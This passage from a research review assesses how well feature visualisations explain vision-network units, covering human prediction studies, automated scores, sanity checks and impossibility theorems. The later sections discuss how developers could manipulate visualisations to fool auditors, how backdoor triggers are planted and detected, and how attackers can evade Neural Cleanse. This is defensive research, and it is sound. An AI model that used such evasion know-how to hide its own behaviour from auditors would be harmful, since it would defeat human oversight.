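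The choice of text also remains a problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is valuable if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and proposes checking whether it is more informative than reading the prompt. The post has no experiment, but it lists kinds of text on which to test Goodfire's descriptions, including gibberish, patterns the model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A corpus of 10 billion tokens could contain very little text of these kinds, in which case a neuron's top-activating passages would not show how it responds to that text.

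## Do the pictures help people predict what a unit will do?

One way to judge an explanation of a unit is to check whether people who have it make better predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures the usefulness of an explanation as the increase in the chance of a correct prediction:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

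*Feature Visualization* recommends optimisation over dataset search because an optimised picture should show what causes a unit to activate and leave out what merely accompanies the cause. If that is right, and if viewers can interpret the pictures, people who have studied a unit's optimised pictures should predict its activations better than people who have studied its dataset examples. Researchers in Tübingen have tested this on more than 2,000 people since 2020 and found no advantage.

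### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports a forced-choice experiment on InceptionV1. In the standard version, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very weakly. The reference images are either all optimised pictures or all photographs from ImageNet. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and picks the one they expect to activate the unit strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors.

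| Participants | Reference images | Optimised pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4 | 92 ± 2 |
| 23 | nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4 | 91 ± 3 |
| 23 | one strong | 64 ± 5 | 73 ± 4 |

Optimised pictures clearly helped, since participants without reference images were close to chance, but photographs helped more in every version. With photographs, the ten people in the first experiment were also more confident and reached correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In the second experiment, accuracy with photographs barely changed, while accuracy with optimised pictures fell by ten points, so 82 per cent may be too high an estimate for optimised pictures.

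People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people, so inexperience does not explain the gap. Badly chosen units do not explain it either. Units that Borowski and colleagues picked for their clear pictures, mostly from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how units respond to natural images. This is a good answer for choosing a practical tool, but it doesn't test the claim about causes. Someone who mistakes a bird detector for a branch detector will still usually pick the right photograph, because the bird in it is probably sitting on a branch.

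### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this mistake would lead to a wrong answer. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. The square in one copy is where it lowers the activation most, and the square in the other is where it lowers it least. The participant picks the copy that still activates the unit more. Someone who thinks the unit responds to branches will wrongly pick the copy with the bird covered.

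The team recruited 323 crowdworkers and tested five conditions, with 50 people in each. Chance was again 50 per cent.

| Reference images | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3 |
| Nine optimised pictures | 67 ± 4 |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four optimised pictures, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67 |

By the survey's measure, the optimised pictures raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, as did the other kinds of reference image. Even this overstates what people learned about the units, because always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible gives 63 per cent without any reference images. The two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

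The margins of error are wide enough that optimised pictures could have an advantage of about five points over photographs. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, since it may cover both an eye and an ear when only one of them matters. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that optimisation fails to isolate causes. The pictures may isolate causes that viewers then can't recognise in a photograph, though this would make little difference to someone inspecting a network by eye.

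### Newer and larger networks

One might expect networks newer than InceptionV1 to be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so according to the superposition hypothesis, fewer features should have to share a unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and about 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks.

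People answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly for every network when they had photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and optimised pictures were less helpful than photographs throughout. Training a network to withstand adversarial examples made its optimised pictures significantly more useful, but they were still far less helpful than photographs.

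This result is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's report that last-layer neurons are far easier to interpret in a modern convolutional network than in InceptionV1, but the two results come from different tests. Cammarata studied the neurons of one layer closely, while the crowdworkers saw units from many layers for a few seconds each.

The 80 per cent also depends on using the most extreme photographs in ImageNet as test images. Zimmermann and colleagues tried less extreme test images for two of the networks. At the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, accuracy with optimised pictures fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99 in 100 images do, so the optimised pictures helped people predict the unit's response to only a tiny fraction of images.

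A unit might respond to different things at different strengths, which would make the harder questions unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations form a single smooth distribution, without a separate peak for the strongest images. But a smooth distribution can still mix several kinds of image, as it might for a unit that responds to both cats and cars.

### A flaw in the forced choice

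Participants can get some answers right from the weakly activating references alone. If these all show corn, and one of the test photographs shows corn too, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about it. Accuracy would have fallen to 50 per cent if the weakly activating references gave no help, but 62 people scored 60.0 per cent on the convolutional network ResNet-50, and 46 people scored 53.6 per cent on a vision transformer.

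This flaw undermines comparisons between networks. The 2023 experiment ranked ResNet-50 above the transformer, by 83 per cent to 80, but the transformer scored about 27 points above its own baseline and ResNet-50 only about 23. The flaw matters less when comparing photographs with optimised pictures, because Borowski and colleagues found a gap of nine points even when participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones, a setup that rules out this shortcut.

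Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks in which participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong option. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The 377 people included in the analysis studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. In the clicking task, random clicking would score 50 and perfect clicking 100. The typical score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and between 71 and 80 for the four more general models of similar size.

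The descriptions showed that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. Inspectors who feel they understand a unit therefore still need to test their interpretation.

Every participant saw nine photographs, nine heatmaps marking where the feature responded, and an optimised picture made with MACO. The results therefore apply to all three together and don't show whether the optimised picture contributed anything.

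### Replacing the judges with a similarity score

Human experiments are expensive, and the 2023 study cost at least $12,000 to cover a small sample of units. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the forced-choice task with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how similar two images look.

Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references and $E^-$ the weakly activating ones. For a test photograph *q*, the method calculates the average similarity *s* to each set and takes the difference:

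$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the photograph that really activates the unit more and $q^-$ is the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]}}.$$

Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1. With α set to 5 for illustration, *p* is about 0.88. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of *p* over 20 such questions. To match the scale of human results, the researchers fitted α on 5 per cent of the units that people had already judged.

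Across individual units, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. Because only about 30 people had judged each unit, chance variation in their answers would limit even a perfect predictor to a correlation of about 0.82. The team then tested the score's predictions on new units, showing 236 people the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks. The results came close to the predictions, which averaged 0.99 for the easiest units and about 0.6 for the hardest.

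Zimmermann and colleagues later scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Using human judges would have cost over $1 billion. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of around −0.5. In an exploratory comparison, features from sparse autoencoders scored no better overall than the original units.

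This ranking is based on photographs, so it is not direct evidence about optimised pictures. The score also includes similarity to the weak references, so it has the same flaw that Colin and colleagues found in the human task. The score uses no information about how a unit works. If visual resemblance alone predicts human accuracy this well, people may also be solving the task mainly by matching images, with little understanding of what causes the activation.

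According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the group is extending the method so that it can train networks to have more interpretable units. Such training might reward units for responding to things that are merely easy to match. Zimmermann and colleagues found that even an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour.

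### Showing a feature turned up and down

In November 2026, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested explanations that show what happens when a feature becomes stronger or weaker. They start with a photograph and the activations *h* that a vision transformer computes for one of its patches. If a sparse autoencoder feature has activation *a* and direction *d*, they change the activations to

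$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,a\,d.$$

The researchers multiply a feature's strength by γ, so 0 removes the feature and 2 doubles its strength. They do this in the patches where the feature is most active, and a separate decoder turns the altered activations back into an image. The photographs that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tails, but many of the birds were also in flight or had prominent tails. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the tail turned whiter, which suggested that the feature represented the tail's colour.

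This approach directly addresses the difference between what activates a feature and what merely appears alongside it, because the researcher changes one feature while the rest of the scene stays largely the same. However, it is not activation maximisation, and the test used an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the judge instead of a person. GPT-5.6-Terra received an explanation of a feature and chose which of two photographs activated it more. The test covered 1,000 features, with five pairs of photographs for each. The vision model represented the two photographs in each pair similarly, but they differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature.

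The table gives the percentage of correct choices for features from two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs. "Photographs" means strongly and weakly activating examples, and "with edits" means those examples plus the altered images.

| Collection | DINOv3: photographs | DINOv3: with edits | SigLIP 2: photographs | SigLIP 2: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
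| NABirds | 73.0 | 74.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB | 70.3 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars | 73.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.9 | 76.2 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

The edits helped in seven of the eight comparisons, by at most 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the smallest gain could be due to chance, although the consistent direction suggests a real effect. Adding weakly activating photographs to strongly activating ones had helped more, by 2 to 7 points. Gu and colleagues also found that only 64 per cent of the edits they checked moved the feature's activation in the intended direction.

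### Have people tested the newer pictures?

Most of the Tübingen results concern the optimisation method in *Feature Visualization*. The newer methods MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS each generally did better than older ones in studies with human participants.

All of these studies compared new optimised pictures with older ones or with no pictures. None compared them with ordinary photographs, which had previously outperformed optimised pictures. VITAL's 95 per cent for units inside a network is not directly comparable with the 92 per cent that Borowski and colleagues found for photographs, because the studies used different networks, units and test images. Even if VITAL matched photographs in a fair comparison, this would not show that it isolates causes, because it builds its pictures of such units from dataset examples.

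The choice of unit may matter as much as the quality of the picture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also describes the MACO experiment, warns that testing individual neurons may be a mistake if a network stores its features in combinations of neurons. It suggests repeating the experiment with meaningful directions in activation space. Colin and colleagues have since tested people on such directions, but they did not test the optimised pictures separately from the photographs.

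### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who use optimised pictures can reply that the experiments don't test the pictures the way analysts use them. *Feature Visualization* uses the pictures to suggest what a unit might respond to, then checks the idea against dataset examples, as with the unit that responded to dog fur. Participants in the covering experiment took between four and nine seconds per question, and they could not run the network on images they chose, as an analyst would.

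This reply is partly right. Synthetic videos led to the discovery that one network ignored frame order, which ordinary videos were unlikely to suggest. But accepting the reply means dropping part of the original claim, because a picture that needs checking against photographs is not evidence of a cause until someone has checked it. The dog unit's first picture, for example, pointed to the wrong answer.

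The VITAL study has come closest to measuring the hypotheses people form from these pictures. In one part of it, people described a picture without knowing its class, and Görgün and colleagues scored each description by its similarity in meaning to the true class name. At the 5th percentile, VITAL's pictures scored about 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods. This shows that people can name what is in a good picture, but not that they would find something unexpected, because the correct answers were ordinary classes such as animals and objects.

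A better test would give analysts a network with a known fault and compare how often they find and repair it with and without the pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a measure of this kind, which it calls debugging utility:

$$P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

The forced-choice experiments took their test photographs from ImageNet, the same collection that supplied the photographic references, which favours dataset examples. *Feature Visualization* suggests that methods based on a dataset may be less helpful for understanding how a model behaves on different data. Any advantage of optimised pictures may therefore be with inputs that the dataset lacks, such as a backdoor's trigger, which these experiments did not test.

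## Do the pictures show how a network handles ordinary inputs?

Researchers can also test a picture without human viewers by feeding it back into the network. A picture made for the class "cat" may show how the network recognises cats if it activates the same units as photographs of cats, but it reveals little about how the network processes photographs if it raises the cat score through different units.

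Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, ran this test on InceptionV1 and found that most of the network processes the standard pictures differently from ordinary inputs. They also proved that knowing which inputs activate a unit most and least is not enough to guarantee good predictions of how it responds to other inputs.

### Following a picture through the layers

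Geirhos and colleagues chose units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. Photographs of cats differ, but most show fur, paws and whiskers, so they should activate some of the same units in earlier layers. A good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate those units too.

To compare two images, the check calculates Spearman's rank correlation between all their activations in one layer, which depends only on the order of the values. Suppose four units have activations of 5, 0, 2 and 1 on a photograph, and 90, 3, 20 and 4 on an optimised picture. Both lists put the units in the same order, so the correlation is 1, even though the picture's activations are much higher. A picture with activations of 3, 90, 4 and 20 reverses the order, so the correlation is −1.

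Any two images have something in common, so the raw correlation needs a scale. For each layer, the researchers calculated the average correlation between photographs of the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), between photographs of different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and between photographs of a class and the pictures made for it ($s_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the last of these:

$$s = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

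A score of 1 means that the pictures resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the average similarity were 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.32 between the pictures and photographs of their class, the score would be 0.1.

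A full comparison of all 1,000 classes in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years, so the team drew ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each and compared a sample of the possible pairs. They left out photographs the network had misclassified.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the rescaled similarity stayed close to 0, meaning that photographs of cats had as little in common with pictures for "cat" as with photographs of flowers or pizzas. The similarity rose in the last third, where some rise is expected because the search increases the class unit's activation and the last layers feed directly into that unit. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

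A mismatch in the earliest layers would matter little, since a picture can have unusual edges and colours and still show the right object. The mismatch in later layers is more serious, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as responding to parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because their check covered only class units in one network, using one visualisation method. The check also gives every activation in a layer equal weight, whether or not it affects the class score. A picture could therefore activate the few units that matter most for "cat" and still score close to 0 on the check.

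Layout may also lower the score, because the check compares activations position by position. A picture filled with cat faces causes activations at positions where a photograph of a cat shows a sofa or a wall, even if the network recognises the cat by its face in both images. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who had studied the pictures predicted a unit's response to photographs better than chance, so the pictures do carry some information about ordinary inputs.

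Another possible explanation is that any unfamiliar image would fail. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in both collections still resembled each other far more than the optimised pictures resembled ImageNet photographs. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. But the researchers accept that optimised pictures may be much more unfamiliar to the network than any photograph. In either case, the pictures are a poor guide to how those layers process photographs.

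### Activations beyond the natural range

Geirhos and colleagues also found that optimised pictures usually activate units much more strongly than natural images do. The check does not measure this difference, because rank correlation ignores the size of activations.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a different kind of model, one that predicts the brain's responses. The researchers optimised an input for the model's version of the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. The predicted response was about four times as strong as for a portrait photograph. They tested only one portrait, shown in greyscale as 64 identical frames, so the comparison doesn't show how close the best photograph would have come.

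In a network trained to withstand adversarial examples, Geirhos and colleagues found a smaller gap between the activations produced by photographs and by optimised pictures. For some units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimised pictures. Constraining the picture can also remove the gap, as it did for the Fourier and MACO pictures in tests by Görgün and colleagues.

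When an optimised picture activates a unit more strongly than ordinary inputs do, it is a limited guide to what the unit does in ordinary use. Suppose a unit's activation never exceeds 10 on photographs, but an optimised picture raises it to 40. The picture partly shows what raises the activation from 10 to 40, which never happens on photographs. Whatever raises it from 2 to 8 on a photograph may be a weaker form of the same pattern, or something else.

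Two very different images can also have the same effect on a network's output. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes "SPOOK" images, which are white canvases with a few optimised marks. An image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, produces very similar lists for a SPOOK image and its chosen target. When the researchers gradually blended each SPOOK image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply and recovered only when the photograph dominated the blend. It should have stayed high throughout if the marks were a faint version of the photograph.

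This is consistent with separate routes to the same result. But the blending experiment measured only the encoder's output, so it doesn't show which layers the routes differ in.

### Do newer methods pass the check?

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so, using a version that averages the Pearson correlation over all layers. The method starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit. Leaving out the random crops, which it applies to both images, the search looks for

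$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[f(x) - \lambda \lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert\big],$$

where *h* is the list of activations in one layer, preferably an early one. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph.

The accentuated images passed, and the conventional pictures did badly again. On average, the accentuated images for a class resembled photographs of that class more than those photographs resembled each other. Much of this success comes from the design of the method, which starts with a photograph and penalises departures from it. Without the penalty, the images became more like conventional visualisations, but a very strong penalty made the later layers match less well.

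Accentuation shows what in a particular photograph activates a unit, which makes it more specific than a conventional picture. For instance, InceptionV1 labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and accentuating the "truck" unit suggested that the network had mistaken a wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck. In a small experiment, people predicted a unit's responses correctly 58.4 per cent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 per cent with dataset examples and 50.3 per cent with no explanation, but the standard errors were about 5 points.

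Starting from a photograph can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated the "school bus" unit on a photograph of an iguana, the image changed substantially, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had found something like a bus in the original. To prevent this, the method adds a mask that shows changes only where the original photograph contributed to the unit's activation.

The VITAL and EnergyDPS papers do not report the check. Zhou and colleagues judged EnergyDPS by image quality and people's ratings, neither of which shows how a network processes the pictures. VITAL matches activations to those of real photographs, which should help, but it ignores where the activations occur. Because the check takes position into account, VITAL might not pass.

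Görgün and colleagues made a related comparison, using five dog breeds and the activations in ResNet50's second-to-last layer. On a two-dimensional map of these activations, photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed. The Fourier pictures for all five breeds fell on a single point away from every photograph, while each VITAL picture fell in the centre of the correct breed's cluster. Such maps can distort distances, but the result suggests that Fourier pictures of different classes can produce similar activations even close to a network's output. The MACO picture for "Maltese dog" scored highest for "silky terrier" and "coral reef".

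A picture could pass the check and still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, because the network would process it like the photographs, but it would suggest that the unit responds to cows. *Feature Accentuation* raises the opposite problem, that revealing such a false cue may require a picture that differs from the original photograph, and the method's penalty discourages such differences.

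### What the extremes reveal about other inputs

Could a perfect method avoid these problems? Geirhos and colleagues studied this mathematically, by giving an imaginary user more than any real search provides. Let *f* be a unit's activation, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, on inputs whose values also lie between 0 and 1. The user receives

$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}),$$

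which are an input with the lowest possible activation, an input with the highest, and the two activations themselves. The user may then apply any rule at all to predict *f*(*x*) for other inputs. The theory considers three tasks: predicting the value exactly, predicting it to within a small error, and deciding only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Proposition 1 gives the user an easy strategy, which is to guess the midpoint between the two activations every time. This guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

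$$|f(x) - m| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}), \qquad \text{where } m = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\min} + f_{\max}).$$

The strategy does not use the pictures $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$. By Theorem 1, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, either for general functions or for neural networks. For any rule and any function *f*, there is another function of the same type, with the same minimum and maximum at the same inputs, on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input.

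Two functions of a single number between 0 and 1 show why:

$$f_1(x) = x^{20}, \qquad f_2(x) = 1 - (1-x)^{20}.$$

Both functions have their minimum, 0, at *x* = 0 and their maximum, 1, at *x* = 1, so the user receives the same information about each. But at *x* = 0.5, the first is about 0.000001 and the second about 0.999999. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by almost 0.5 in either case. A higher guess would be further off for the first function, and a lower guess would be further off for the second, so 0.5 is the best the user can do.

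Theorem 2 covers deciding which extreme is closer. At 0.5, the first function is close to its minimum and the second is close to its maximum, so any answer the user gives is wrong for one of them.

The proof uses an even simpler pair. One function stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme inputs and then rises linearly. The other rises first and reaches its maximum at the halfway point. A large enough neural network can compute either function exactly, and for each function there is a set of training data on which that function would have the lowest possible average error. Knowing that *f* is a well-trained neural network therefore doesn't help.

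The user may know more than this. The table shows whether various kinds of extra knowledge would guarantee success. Exact and approximate prediction have the same answers, so they share a column.

| What the user knows about *f* | Predict its value? | Tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network with the lowest possible average error on its training data | No | No |
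| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of flat or straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine and has one input | Yes | Yes |
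| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Knowing a limit on the function's rate of change helps the user only if the limit is tight enough. Suppose *f* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. If its slope can never exceed 1, *f* must be a straight line, and the user can predict every value. If the slope can reach 2, both functions from the proof are possible, and the user can again only guess the midpoint.

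Convexity rules out some functions but leaves too many. For example, *x* and *x*²⁰ are both convex and have the same extremes, but at 0.85 the first is 0.85 and the second is about 0.04. The best guess, halfway between them, is still wrong by about 0.4.

The result for affine functions is the most surprising, because these are simpler than almost any unit in a real network. Consider two units that each receive two pixels:

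$$g_1 = 0.99x_1 + 0.01(1-x_2), \qquad g_2 = 0.01x_1 + 0.99(1-x_2).$$

Both units respond most strongly when the first pixel is fully bright and the second fully dark, and least when the reverse is true. But the first unit depends almost entirely on the first pixel and the second unit on the second, so if both pixels are bright, the activations are 0.99 and 0.01. A picture can therefore show everything that raises a unit's activation without showing which part matters most.

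This example depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the limit is instead on the overall size of the input, each pixel's brightness in the best input is proportional to its weight, as in the earlier example with weights 3 and 4. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty in the search could make affine functions predictable in this way. But it would not generally help with the curved functions that deeper units compute.

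### Guarantees and typical networks

The theorems concern the worst case, so they show only that the user cannot be sure of predicting well. The user might still predict well for most units in most trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues use this point to reconcile their theory with the human experiments, in which people did better than chance. People's way of interpreting pictures may happen to suit the units they saw, even though it would be wrong for other possible units. The theorems leave open how often training produces units that would mislead people, which matters to anyone studying a real network.

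Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions, so training could easily produce them. This makes the counterexamples plausible but doesn't show that they are common. Estimating how common they are would require a good theory of which functions training tends to produce, and they describe this as an open problem.

The theorems also concern the largest error on any possible input, including images of coloured static. Someone who only needs to predict responses to photographs could tolerate large errors on static. Because the theory does not separate the two kinds of input, the sanity check is more direct evidence about photographs.

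The main theorems assume that the user sees only the extremes. In practice, researchers can add dataset examples from the whole range of activations. A single measurement at 0.5 would distinguish *x*²⁰ from 1 − (1 − *x*)²⁰. If the user also knew that the function only rises, a reading near 0 at that point would show that the function is also near 0 for every input below 0.5.

Adding only the strongest dataset examples would help much less. Geirhos and colleagues note that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ greatly near those peaks. Even examples from the whole range don't provide a strict guarantee, because no dataset covers more than a tiny part of the possible images. But the user can learn from them about the kinds of image in the dataset, which is often what the user wants to know.

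The theory suggests that simpler units in real networks should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using data on how well people had interpreted each one. They started searches from photographs that strongly activated a unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. For an affine unit, the direction would not change. Units with smaller changes in the first few steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (the correlation between direction change and interpretability was −0.36). The relationship was weaker over the whole search, and a second measure of simplicity was not significantly related to interpretability. The researchers regard the result as preliminary.

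### Audits and exploration

Whoever controls a model can make its visualisations misleading while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost unchanged. This is a problem for outside audits because a developer may want to hide, for example, a classifier's reliance on gender. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues had proposed building visualisation into the testing of AI applications. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that a regulator, or anyone else who did not train the model, should not rely on visualisation. They don't know whether developers will ever attempt this, but argue that an audit method should not depend on the developer's good intentions.

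The same caution applies to a company that downloads someone else's model. Other researchers have shown that a model's developer can also manipulate the dataset examples, so comparing the pictures with those examples is not a complete safeguard. An outside auditor therefore also needs to see how the model behaves on inputs the auditor has chosen.

For models that nobody has manipulated, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other methods. For example, if the picture for "dog" in the cat-and-dog network contains a lot of grass, that is a reason to compare the network's scores for photographs of cats on lawns and dogs on carpets. If the lawns raise the "dog" score, that is the evidence that the network relies on grass. The test is still worth running if the picture contains no grass, because the network may rely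 on it anyway.

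## Can these methods find hidden faults before a model is deployed?

When researchers search an ordinary network for hidden faults, they have no known answer to check their findings against. A picture may suggest that a classifier relies on watermarks when it doesn't, or the pictures may look normal even when the network has a real fault. Planting a backdoor solves this problem because the researchers choose the trigger and can check an investigator's answer against it.

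A planted backdoor also tests optimised pictures on inputs missing from the dataset, where they may work better than dataset examples. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have rarely found previously unknown bugs, which they attribute partly to the tools' reliance on datasets.

### The smallest change that reaches a class

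If a checkerboard in the corner makes a network answer "dog" for any picture, then the same small change to every picture is enough to produce that answer. Getting the network to answer with an unaffected class usually takes a much larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect such faults.

For each class *t*, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 leaves the photograph as it is and 1 replaces it with the pattern:

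$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta.$$

The search uses many clean photographs *x* at once and minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the network *f* assigns the altered photographs to class *t*. The second term sums the mask's values to measure how much of each photograph the pattern covers. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the network assigns more than 99 per cent of the altered photographs to class *t*.

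This search is close to activation maximisation for a class output, but it looks for one change that works on many photographs. It also penalises the size of the change but not how unnatural it looks, so it penalises a checkerboard, which a natural-image prior would discourage, no more than any other pattern of the same size.

The result is one mask size $s_t$ per class. To find unusually small ones, the method compares each size with the median:

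$$\text{index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}.$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances between the sizes and their own median. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose seven classes have mask sizes of 12, 58, 62, 66, 70, 74 and 78. The median is 66 and the MAD is 8, so the first class has an index of about 4.6 and the method flags it. The rule needs several classes, because in a two-class network like the cat-and-dog one, both sizes would lie equally far from the median and both indices would always be 0.67.

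Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six infected networks and a clean version of each. They had infected four themselves, using a small white square as the trigger, and the other two came from the inventors of a different attack. The highest index was above 3 in every infected network and below 2 in every clean one. The method identified the infected class each time, but it also flagged 23 uninfected classes in one face-recognition network and one uninfected class in another.

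The recovered pattern does not always match the attacker's trigger. For the white squares, it appeared in the right place but was often a little smaller. For the other attack, it still activated the backdoor, but it appeared in a different part of the picture and covered less than a sixth of the original trigger's area. An inspector who expected to see the attacker's trigger would have been misled.

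Even an imperfect copy of a trigger can be useful. When Wang, Yao and colleagues briefly retrained the networks on correctly labelled photographs containing the recovered pattern, the original triggers' success rate fell from at least 97 per cent to at most 6.7 per cent. They also built a runtime filter that flags an image when the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered pattern are unusually active. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the filter missed fewer than 2 per cent of images containing the trigger in the white-square networks. In the other two networks it missed 4.3 and 28.5 per cent, probably because the recovered patterns and the original triggers affected the neurons differently.

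An attacker who knows the method can work around it. On a traffic-sign network, detection failed once the white square covered about a fifth of the picture. Detection also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small masks were no longer unusual. If a trigger works only on pictures of one class, the method has to search every pair of classes.

A much larger test came from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls trigger inversion, the general name for such searches, "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds. It measures success by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. In the image classification and object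 detection rounds it lists, the best trigger-inversion team scored between 0.86 and 0.96. At an AUC of 0.91, the clean model gets the higher score in about one pair out of eleven.

These figures cover only the rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, more than half of the total. Reese and colleagues explain that the approach assumes a small, consistent trigger and works poorly when several triggers lead to the same class.

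### Can people recognise the trigger?

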